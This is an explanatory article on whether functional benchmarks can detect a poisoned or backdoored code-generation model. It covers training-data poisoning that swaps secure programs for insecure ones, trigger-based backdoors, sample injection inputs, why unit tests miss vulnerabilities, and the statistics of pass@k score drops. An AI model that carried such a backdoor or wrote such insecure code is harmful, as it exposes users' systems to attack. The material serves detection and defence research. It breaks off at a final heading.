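# Can functional correctness benchmarks reveal a poisoned code generator?

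## What a poisoned code generator is and how code models are tested

A code generator is a language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary language, or continues a program that a person has begun. Developers train it on very large collections of existing code, mostly from public sites such as GitHub, and often train it further on a smaller set for a particular job. Anyone who can slip altered examples into either collection gains some influence over the programs the model writes. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A poisoned code generator was trained partly on examples altered to make it write insecure code, meaning programs that work but that an attacker can exploit.

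Developers mostly judge code generators by functional benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with automatic tests that check whether each program gives the expected results. Whether the scores can also reveal poisoning depends on what the poison changes and what the tests measure.

### How altered examples change a model

Fine-tuning is the second, smaller round of training. A code generator is typically fine-tuned on pairs, each containing a task description *x* and a program *y* that carries out the task. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make *y* more probable when *x* is the prompt, by lowering the sum of −log p(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs. The model learns whatever patterns connect the descriptions with the programs, including bad ones.

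*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) describes poisoning a clean pair, which joins a description to a secure program, by replacing the program with an insecure one that does the same job. The description contains no odd word that would reveal the tampering, and the new program is valid code. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) gives an example in C. The original program reads input with `fgets`, which limits the number of characters it accepts. The replacement uses `gets`, which has no limit, so overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, a flaw called a buffer overflow that attackers have exploited for decades.

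A small amount of poisoned data can greatly affect the code a model writes for one kind of request and hardly affect the rest. Suppose that a fine-tuning set holds 10,000 pairs, that 60 of them concern opening an encrypted connection, and that poisoning gives 45 of those 60 insecure solutions. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its data would write insecure connection code three times in four, although fewer than one pair in 200 had changed. It would still learn ordinary programming from the other 9,940 pairs. Real models don't follow the proportions this closely, because they keep habits from earlier training and apply what they learn to similar requests. The kind of request for which a poisoned model writes insecure code is its target pattern.

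Poison can enter during pre-training or fine-tuning. Improta's 2024 paper describes three routes: an attacker may publish an altered dataset, publish a poisoned model and pass it off as a copy of a known one, or leave insecure code in public repositories from which developers later collect training data. The victim does the training or downloading, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers. Outsiders can seldom check for poison themselves because, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), developers often disclose little about their training data.

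### With a trigger and without one

A developer might ask a code model for a Python function that starts another program. Python's `subprocess.call()` does this, and its `shell=True` setting passes the command to the operating system's command interpreter. If part of the command comes from a user, that user may be able to add a second command of their own. A model with triggerless poisoning writes `shell=True` whenever it gets a request of this kind, even if the prompt contains nothing unusual.

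Suppose a different model answers the same request safely unless the file on the developer's screen contains one odd variable name, in which case it writes `shell=True`. This model has a backdoor, and the variable name is the trigger. Other triggers might be a fixed phrase or a rare word. A tester can expose triggerless poisoning with an ordinary request of the right kind, but a backdoor may stay hidden however many ordinary requests the tester tries.

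Researchers differ on whether to classify backdoor attacks as data poisoning. Ji and colleagues separate data poisoning, which concerns the training data, from backdoor attacks, which concern the prompt. Improta treats backdoors as one class of targeted poisoning, which seems the better convention because backdoors are often put into a model by altering its training data. Untargeted poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything. It is much easier for testers to detect, because functional benchmarks measure general drops in performance.

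The `shell=True` flaw is CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of types of software weakness maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. CWE-125 is reading past the end of a block of memory, and CWE-190 is arithmetic that produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. Researchers often draw their test cases from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. A weakness here is a type of mistake, and Ji and colleagues note that it becomes a vulnerability when an attacker finds and exploits it in an actual program.

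The numbers matter because "insecure" is too broad to test. A model may handle database queries carefully and still choose an ineffective encryption setting. Improta's 2025 dataset holds 1,610 pairs of descriptions and Python programs, and 375 of the descriptions have both a secure and an insecure program. The weaknesses fall into three groups: untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, insecure configuration, and poor protection of data. A claim that a model is secure should come with a list of the weaknesses checked.

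### What a functional benchmark contains

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known functional benchmark for code, along with OpenAI's early Codex models. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems. For each one, the model receives the first line of a function, which fixes its name and inputs, and an English description of what it should do, often with worked examples. In one problem, the function must take a list of whole numbers and return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12 (5 + 7), because Python counts positions from zero. The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and the easier ones resemble job interview questions.

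The model writes the body of the function. The testing software then runs the function on prepared cases, 7.7 per problem on average, and compares the results with the expected ones. The model passes a problem only if its program succeeds on every case, as *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) states. The same paper describes the usual companion benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which has 974 entry-level Python problems, 500 of them reserved for testing.

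Chen and colleagues made three decisions that have shaped most later work. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had already trained on a large part of GitHub, including solutions to popular exercises. They counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, however it was written, and argued against similarity metrics, which score how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* programs for a task passes all its tests.

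They also ran every generated program inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because untrusted code can damage the machine it runs on. HumanEval's design thus considered security only to protect the tester, and whether a program is safe to use does not affect its score. Ji and colleagues worried in 2024 that this might lead developers to neglect security in training, since HumanEval was then the most prominent benchmark and there were few public benchmarks for the security of generated code.

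### The benchmarks developers rely on in late 2026

The large developers have since dropped HumanEval from the tables they use to present their models. The public benchmarks in the coding table for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, are Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE 1.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and a composite coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The coding rows for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November, are FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. These benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through longer tasks on their own by reading files, running commands and correcting their mistakes.

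SWE-bench, an older family of benchmarks, is falling out of use, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a DeepLearning.AI article from June 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that a model must fix a reported bug in a real open-source project, and that the widely used Verified version uses the project's own tests to check the fix.

DeepSWE also uses real projects, but its tasks are new. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, counts 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. The tasks were written from scratch, so the answers are less likely to have been in models' training data. Each task has a handwritten checking program that tests the finished software's observable behavior, so the agent can implement it in any way.

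Each Terminal-Bench task has its own self-contained computer environment, a human-verified solution, and tests that check the agent's work. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, which Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page sorts under software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. The maintainers drop tasks that the latest models solve every time, because those tasks no longer distinguish between models.

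FrontierCode goes furthest beyond plain testing. It assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, graders combine hidden tests with a rubric written by a project maintainer, and a change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. The rubric covers correct behaviour, regression safety (old features must still work), a clean build and clean style, and the project's conventions. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, gives a similar list: correctness, test quality, scope, style and codebase standards. Neither list includes security. A careful maintainer might well add a security requirement to the rubric for a particular task, but someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the rubric included one.

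Launch tables often have rows under the heading "cybersecurity", and these are easy to misread. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A high score shows that the model has this skill, but it implies very little about whether the model will write a secure login page when a customer asks for one.

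### Two questions about one table of scores

The person judging whether a code generator is poisoned usually has the model and a table of its benchmark scores. They may have downloaded the model or just fine-tuned it on data from elsewhere. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed 3,192,960 on its *Models* page in October 2026. Developers have built more than 170,000 on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Many of these models come from individuals or small groups that users know almost nothing about.

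In a well-documented case, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports scores for Thinking Machines' model Inkling-Small before and after Cognition trained it further for coding. The model's score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 17.4 to 60.1 on DeepSWE 1.1, and from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the model. But Cognition plans to share its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, with industry partners, and the comparison doesn't measure how safely the model writes code. Someone who downloads a stranger's model is in the same position, with less reason to trust it.

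Whether a model is insecure depends on its output, so a tester can examine this directly by giving the model requests in which a weakness could arise and counting how many of the resulting programs have one. This gives a vulnerability rate that applies only to the requests and weaknesses tested.

The other is whether someone has made the model insecure by tampering, which concerns its history. Ji and colleagues rightly treat the two as separate kinds of risk. Models that nobody has attacked still write insecure code frequently, because public repositories contain many programs with known flaws and the people who gather training data do not reliably filter them out. A high vulnerability rate is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A low rate is not very reassuring either, because a poisoned model with a narrow target pattern could match its rivals on a broad set of security prompts and still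 fail badly on the one kind of request the attacker targeted.

To make progress on the second question, a tester needs to estimate what the model would have written without the poison. The natural comparison is with a clean control, which is the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on the same data minus the altered examples. A developer who did the fine-tuning may be able to build at least an approximate control if they can find a version of the data they trust, but someone who only downloaded the model usually cannot. Even a clear difference from the control would not establish intent, because a call to `gets` is the same training example whether a careless programmer or a saboteur wrote it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, above all from records of who supplied the data.

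A company may accept a model that is insecure in the ordinary way, as long as people or tools review its code. If someone has tampered with the model, the company also has to ask what else came from the same source and whether its reviewers have been looking for the right flaw.

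## Why an insecure program passes the same unit tests as a secure one

### One lookup written two ways

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that takes a user's name and returns that user's email address from a database. A model might write either of these, where `db` is an open connection to the database:

```python
def email_by_parameter(db, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
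    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()

def email_by_pasting(db, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The first function uses a parameterised query. It sends the database a fixed SQL command with a question mark in place of the name, and sends the name separately, so the database treats every character of it as part of a name. The second function inserts the name directly into the text of the command, so any SQL in the name becomes part of the command.

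A unit test for this task might fill a small table with users called alice, bob and carol, look up alice, and compare the result with her address. Both functions pass. Both also return an empty list for a name that isn't in the table. A benchmark that ran only these tests would give the two functions the same score.

They differ on the input `zed' OR 'a'='a`. The apostrophe after "zed" ends the quoted name early, and the pasted command becomes:

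```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'zed' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' equals 'a' in every row, the database returns every address in the table. The parameterised version looks for a user with that string as a name, finds nobody, and returns an empty list. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes the same attack on a program that is supposed to let users search only their own items. Attackers don't need to study each target closely. In 2008, according to MITRE, one attack string worked against many different programs and compromised a large number of web servers.

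If a test looks up a user called O'Brien, the pasting function produces `name = 'O'Brien'`, which is not valid SQL, and the database reports a syntax error. The parameterised function returns the address. A tester who included such a name would therefore fail the insecure function, even without thinking about security. MITRE uses the name O'Reilly to warn against fixing the problem by stripping out apostrophes, which may make a program harder to attack but causes it to record the wrong name.

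A functional test catches SQL injection only if one of its ordinary inputs happens to contain a character with a special meaning in SQL. Suppose a program looks up an account by pasting the user's text after `WHERE id = `, with no quotation marks because the account ID is a number. No ordinary account number can break this command, so the program passes the test, but the input `7 OR 1=1` still returns every row.

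### What it takes to expose a weakness

A tester needs a hostile input to expose SQL injection or path traversal (CWE-22), in which a program that should read files from one folder can be made to read files elsewhere. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 307 tasks, each with functional and security tests drawn from the same description. One task is to load a YAML settings file from a given folder. The functional tests include an empty file, a short list and a file that doesn't exist. The security tests use a file that could run code when loaded, a path that leads outside the folder, and a file whose entries expand until they exhaust the machine's memory. A program can pass all of these functional tests and fail all of the security tests.

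Insecure programs often contain a defence that works on ordinary inputs. In one of the path traversal cases that Patir and colleagues describe, a model tried to confine requests to a folder with `os.path.join`, the standard Python function for attaching a file name to a folder. If the file name is itself a full path, the function silently drops the folder, which a reviewer could easily miss. As a result, the program listed the contents of a system directory.

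Even a test that supplies a hostile input may miss a vulnerability if it checks only the return value. Patir and colleagues show two programs that receive the same malicious path and both return `None`, Python's empty value, with no sign of an error. One rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and happened to fail. Only a record of what each program did while running distinguishes them. For the same reason, the security tests in *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also measure running time, check for invalid use of memory, and look for unwanted changes to data.

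Other weaknesses appear only in a hostile environment. Take two ways of fetching a web page with `requests`, a widely used Python library:

```python
requests.get(url)
requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The second call turns off the check on the server's certificate, the signed document that shows the server belongs to the site it represents. When the server is genuine, both calls fetch the same page. The address may be ordinary too, because the danger comes from somebody between the user and the site who answers in the site's place. To expose the difference, a tester has to set up a server with a false certificate and check that the program refuses to connect. samsclass.info's lecture slides, *Security Testing*, illustrate this with GotoFail, a flaw in Apple's encryption software that skipped part of this verification. The slides show functional tests run with the flaw present, then cover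 security tests.

A program's environment includes the rest of the computer. *Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) describes an Internet Explorer feature that blocked websites without a content rating. The feature depended on a separate software library, and if that library failed to load, the user could browse without restriction. A tester could have tried many addresses without finding this fault. Thompson and Whittaker found such faults by intercepting the program's requests to the operating system and returning errors. They say testers usually test disk, memory and network failures only superficially because these are hard to produce in a laboratory.

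For some weaknesses, a tester does best to inspect the method. A website that lets people reset their passwords typically emails them a link containing a secret token, and anyone who can guess the token can take over the account. Here are two ways to make one:

```python
import random, secrets

def token_from_random():
    return "%032x" % random.getrandbits(128)

def token_from_secrets():
    return secrets.token_hex(16)
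```

Both functions return 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Both pass unit tests that check the length and characters of a token and whether a thousand calls give a thousand different tokens. Python's `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, a generator designed for simulations, whose internal state is 624 numbers of 32 bits. Each token reveals four of them, so somebody who collects 156 tokens in a row can work out the state and calculate every later token, including the one in another user's reset link. The `secrets` module uses the operating system's random generator, which is designed to prevent this.

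Statistical tests of randomness wouldn't help much, since the Mersenne Twister passes most of them. A tester could write a program that reconstructs the generator's state and predicts the next token, but that test would work only against the Mersenne Twister, and the tester would have to suspect its use first. Someone reading the code could see which generator it uses in a few seconds.

Security tests can miss such problems too. Programs that store passwords normally mix a random value, called a salt, into each password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password get different stored values. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) reports a DualGauge benchmark task that called for a fixed salt, which defeats this purpose. The resulting program passed all the task's security tests.

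Thompson and Whittaker imagine a media player that plays every file correctly but leaves unencrypted copies in temporary storage. Tests that only check playback would miss the copies, but a tester could find them by monitoring the disk or reading the program.

### What a test run can show

*Why security testing is hard* (Thompson, 2003) explains that testing is fairly good at detecting when a program fails to do what its designers intended, but does not detect everything else the program may do along the way. Most functional tests check a list of intended behaviours for items that are missing or wrong, so an insecure program may pass them while also doing something that is not on the list. In Thompson's column *Take It From Me*, a security tester starts the day with bug reports that colleagues have marked as minor, because serious security flaws often have faint symptoms, such as an unexplained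 temporary file or a few extra network packets.

There is also a problem of sampling. Let *H* be the set of inputs on which the insecure program behaves differently from the secure one. If none of the benchmark's test inputs falls in *H*, the two programs get identical scores. Suppose that a tester draws *n* inputs at random from ordinary use, and that each has a probability *q* of falling in *H*. The chance that all of them miss is

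(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one name in a hundred contains an apostrophe, ten tests will miss the pasted query about 90% of the time, and 500 tests less than 1% of the time. If the lookup uses account numbers, *q* is zero and no number of ordinary tests will find the weakness. But an attacker can search for a member of *H* deliberately, and needs only one. A claim that a program is secure therefore has to cover every input an attacker could choose, while a functional score covers only a sample of the inputs the test's author expected.

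So far the difficulty is only that the tester lacks the right input or environment. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, identify a deeper one. They call the sequence of states in a single run a trace, and they represent a system by the set *T* of all the traces it can produce. Some policies are trace properties, which means they can be expressed as a set *P* of acceptable traces. A system complies with such a policy if all its traces are acceptable, or *T* ⊆ *P*. Access control is an example, because one can check from a single run whether each operation was within the rights of the person who requested it. If users may read only their own row, the run with `zed' OR 'a'='a` violates that policy by itself, so one well-chosen test is enough to reveal the violation.

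Other policies cannot be judged one run at a time. Noninterference, for example, requires that commands from users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. A run's trace is allowed only if the system also produces a matching trace with the same low-clearance events but without the high-clearance commands. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on whole sets of traces a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined had to be expressed as one.

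For example, a program might compare a guess with a secret code from left to right and stop at the first wrong character. It rejects every wrong guess, so each run is correct on its own. But guesses that begin correctly take slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who compares the timing of many runs can work out the code one character at a time.

The token functions fit here too, and Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example. In it, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and it satisfies a policy that its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that were already permitted, yet it reveals the secret. Similarly, a functional description of a reset token permits any string of 32 suitable characters, and `token_from_random` returns only such strings, but its fault is in how one token relates to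 the next.

A tester can detect some insecure programs by comparing runs. If a program hashes the same password twice and gets the same result, it isn't using a fresh salt each time. But a standard unit test checks one output for one input, so it doesn't make this comparison.

### Passing suites on vulnerable programs

Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, which cover 31 types of weakness. Each insecure solution passes all of the task's functional tests but fails at least one security test. These examples prove that functional and security scores can differ across a fair range of weaknesses.

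*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) starts from 226 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities found in particular products. For each one, an AI agent wrote a functional suite and a security test, and a script ran both on the vulnerable code and on the repaired code. In 215 of the 226 cases, the functional suite passed on both versions, while the security test failed on the vulnerable one and passed on the repaired one. The agent was aiming for this result, so the figure doesn't measure how often the projects' own tests would have missed the flaw. But it does show that code with almost any of these vulnerabilities can pass a working functional suite. The programs in *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) also start out passing every functional test and failing every security test.

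In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write four kinds of network software, without arranging the outcome in advance. In the relevant conditions, the agent received five to eight functional tests and up to three rounds to repair failures, and every finished program passed its tests. The researchers then attacked the programs.

One task was to reassemble internet messages that arrive in fragments. If fragments overlap, different machines may assemble different messages, which attackers can exploit, so the standard requires the program to discard the whole message. The model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that passed every test they were given, but they sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlap, although the instructions had listed the rule. Leaving out attacks with no clear result, 8 of 9 succeeded against the first program, 8 of 9 against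 the second and 6 of 7 against the third. When the same model received a full security specification, 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attacks succeeded. This case was unusually bad, since no attacks on this task succeeded against the median model's programs, even without the full specification.

The result was much broader for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Fourteen models wrote 42 programs under the fullest instructions, and the same attack succeeded against all 42. None of the programs checked the pattern of capital and small letters in a reply, a check that makes replies harder to forge. Thirteen of the 14 models could name the check when asked, but the security specification did not require it, and omitting it did not cause any functional test to fail.

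Li and colleagues also suspect that functional tests can make an agent's code less secure when the agent uses them to revise it. Attacks on web-forwarding programs written by the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time when it did. This is weak evidence, because with four attacks on each of three programs, the rise was only from three successes to five. The explanation is plausible, though, because an agent that rewrites code until the tests pass could remove a defence that the tests never exercise.

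*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems to write or repair security-related code, and confirmed 170 that passed the functional checks but were vulnerable. In one, the agent had to repair a program that built an operating-system command from user text. It limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests contained only harmless text, and the program passed them. All seven systems used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the proportion of vulnerable attempts is weak evidence about current agents. The proportion also depends on which attempts the automatic screening flagged for manual review.

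The researchers did not poison any of these models, but a poisoned model could write more programs like these without scoring lower on a functional benchmark.

### Whether larger test suites help

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that HumanEval's tests were too few and too easy. Their tool, EvalPlus, raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. The pass@k scores of 26 models fell on the enlarged benchmark, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9% depending on *k*. One problem is to return, in sorted order, the elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order.

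EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asks it for inputs that test difficult cases. It then makes many small changes to those inputs, runs the model's program and the reference solution on each, and compares the outputs. This would catch the pasted SQL query if any input contained an apostrophe. But the apostrophe would probably have to come from ChatGPT or an existing test, because the basic changes to text are to remove a piece, repeat a piece, or replace a piece with an altered version of itself, and none of these adds an apostrophe to a name like "alice".

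Some features of EvalPlus make it less likely to find security flaws. Liu and colleagues specify the conditions that a valid input must meet, such as being a positive number, and discard any input that breaks them. This is fair to the models, because the task description doesn't state what should happen to invalid input. But attackers don't have to meet those conditions, and many hostile inputs are ones that a careful test author would call invalid. Comparison with a reference also doesn't work for the token functions, because two correct programs should never produce the same output. HumanEval also has few tasks in which a security flaw could arise.

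Larger functional suites help detect weaknesses that also disturb ordinary use, but I would not expect them to help with the rest, because detection depends on *q* in the formula above. A suite of 764 tests is very likely to catch a flaw that one ordinary input in a hundred exposes, but it is no better than ten tests if no ordinary input exposes the flaw. Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of tests matters more than their number. They cut their suites to about 16 tests per problem, chosen by which faulty programs each test rejects, and still detected almost as many wrong programs.

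The same idea applies to security. Li and colleagues wrote a secure version of each of their four programs, with defences they could switch off one at a time. They accepted an attack as a valid test only if it failed against the complete program and succeeded with the relevant defence switched off. A functional test suite could be checked the same way. If it still passes with every defence switched off, its score contains no information about those defences, however many tests it has.

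### When the secure program fails the test

Sometimes the insecure program passes a functional test that the secure one fails. Unit tests need an expected answer, which is difficult to provide for a function whose output is supposed to be unpredictable. A programmer may get round this by seeding the generator, recording the token it produces, and requiring the same token in every later run. The version built on `random` passes this test, but the version built on `secrets` can't because `secrets` doesn't allow a seed to be set.

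Farinha found milder cases. He gave a coding agent 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, with and without a list of security requirements. With the list, programs passing all their security tests rose from 26 to 46, while those passing all their functional tests fell from 25 to 20. Twenty-three tasks newly passed every security test, and 17 of those failed at least one functional test. Farinha traced seven of the 17 to programs that enforced a security requirement the test had not allowed for. The others came from details the task never stated, faults in the testing software, and two coding mistakes.

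A second experiment used BaxBench, whose 28 tasks call for complete web applications. Six programs written to the requirements failed functional tests that the ordinary versions had passed. One didn't start because the test supplied a secret of only 11 characters. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test used "pass1". A third rejected a request with a field that the specification didn't mention, and a fourth rejected a request that didn't state its content type. The other two failed because they were broken.

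These experiments are small, and Farinha tested requirements from his own manual and sorted the failures himself after seeing the results. Nine tasks got worse and four got better, so the drop from 25 to 20 could easily be chance. But individual cases still show that the benchmark can mark sensible behavior wrong, as it does when a program refuses "pass1". A slightly higher functional score is therefore not a reliable sign of a healthy model, because the lower-scoring model may be the stricter one.

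Security tests can make the same mistake. *AuraForge* (2026), which describes a system for generating such tests, warns that a test tied to one particular safeguard may reject a program that provides equal protection somewhere else. Strict programs can also prevent a security test from finishing. In one BaxBench task, the security test had to log in before it could attack, but the program rejected the login because it included the same undeclared field that the functional test had sent. In that experiment, the security tests did not produce a complete result for ten of the 28 programs written to the requirements, compared with five of the ordinary ones.

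## Comparing pass@k before and after training

Training on insecure programs may also make a model slightly worse at programming in general, which would lower its functional score. To interpret a drop, a tester has to know how much the score varies by chance and which model to use as the baseline.

### How to calculate pass@k

Suppose a model writes *n* programs for one problem and *c* of them pass all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes as

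pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all the problems.

If *n* = 10 and *c* = 4, six of the ten programs fail, so the estimate for *k* = 1 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. For *k* = 5, only 6 of the 252 possible groups of five programs contain nothing but failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/252 = 0.976.

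Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate of 0.4, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵, gives 0.922, but this method is biased downward. Chen and colleagues avoided it and generated 200 programs per problem for values of *k* up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) advises making *n* at least two to four times *k*. If *n* equals *k*, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1.

The formula assumes that the *n* programs are independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that enter the number of test cases as *n* instead. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed the problem, but this misreading would give it a pass@5 of 0.976.

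### How far a score moves by chance

With one program per problem, pass@1 is the share of problems solved. A model that solves 140 of HumanEval's 164 problems scores 85.4%. It would score slightly differently on another 164 problems of the same kind, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score *s* on *N* problems, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), which is 2.8 percentage points here.

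Suppose the model solves 140 problems before fine-tuning and 131 afterwards, a fall of 5.5 points. If the two scores came from independent runs on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 points. Dividing the fall by its standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.3. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time, so chance could easily explain the fall. A fall to 121 gives *z* ≈ 2.6, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. On this calculation, the model would have to solve at least 14 fewer problems, a fall of 8.5 points, for the difference to be significant.

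The usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, is also less reliable for small benchmarks because it relies on an approximation that works best with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 100 questions and found that these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves every problem, the interval has zero width, as if the score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 164 out of 164, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%.

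Newer agent benchmarks are often smaller than HumanEval. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### Comparing the results problem by problem

The calculation above does not account for both models having attempted the same problems. Problems that both solve or both fail don't help in deciding which model is better, so only the changed results matter. If the models are equally good, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the tester can treat the changed results as tosses of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this principle in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts an exact version of it to language models.

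The fall from 140 to 131 might consist of 12 problems lost and 3 gained. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the fall is significant (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.035). But it might also consist of 30 problems lost and 21 gained. The p-value is then about 0.26, because a net loss of nine is unremarkable when 51 results have changed. The totals are the same in both cases, so the tester needs both models' results on every problem.

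Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided test, which counts only losses as evidence and gives a p-value of 0.018 for the first case. This is reasonable if the tester decided beforehand to look only for a drop.

Results can change even if the model has not. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors cause these changes because they can add up until the model outputs a different word. On 164 problems, these rates would mean two to five changed results. The tests mostly took the model's most probable answer, so a tester who samples programs at random should expect more changes, and can count them by running the clean model twice.

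The test is very sensitive when there are enough questions. With about 20,000, Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.3-point drop in a compressed model. On HumanEval, the smallest drop that can reach two-sided significance is 3.7 points, which is six problems lost and none gained.

Some questions contribute almost nothing to this sensitivity. In ten slightly randomised runs on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 were either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, and Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving such questions out when the aim is to detect damage. With several benchmarks, pooling all the results works best if the damage is widespread, while a test based on the largest single drop works best if only one benchmark is affected. The largest-drop test seems more suitable for poisoning with a narrow target pattern, but it still requires a benchmark that contains the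 relevant tasks.

### Writing several programs for each problem

Testing only one program per problem can miss partial damage. If a model solved a problem nine times in ten before training and six times in ten after, there is still a better than even chance that one program from before and one from after will both pass. With ten programs from each, the tester can compare the pass rates.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval for typical models that solve about half the problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes the variation in a model's answers to the same problem,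 and pairing removes much of the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others.

Ten programs for each of 164 problems make 1,640 results. Treating these results as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points for a score of 85.4%, which is too small if the score is meant to describe programming ability in general, because the programs still cover only 164 problems.

However, a tester might care only about those 164 problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, February 2026 guidance from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for the fixed benchmark are narrower because they don't account for the choice of questions. Enough repeated runs could therefore establish that fine-tuning had lowered a model's HumanEval score by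 one point, and still leave it unclear whether the model had become worse at programming in general.

The figures from Wang are thresholds for significance, and a tester would miss a true loss of exactly that size about half the time. To plan a test, one has to ask what loss it would detect reliably. Miller's formula for the number of problems is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the loss to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a problem. The constants give an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% standard. In an example with no random variation in the answers, Miller sets *V* at 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point loss takes 969 problems.

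Miller also gives values for models whose answers do vary. With these values, a test on 164 problems would reliably detect a loss of 14.6 points if each model writes one program per problem, or 8.3 points if it writes ten. A fine-tuned model and its clean control should resemble each other more than Miller's hypothetical pair, so the test would probably detect smaller losses too. This kind of calculation is called power analysis, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends it when choosing a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, wrote that document for outside evaluators.

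### How a large *k* hides damage

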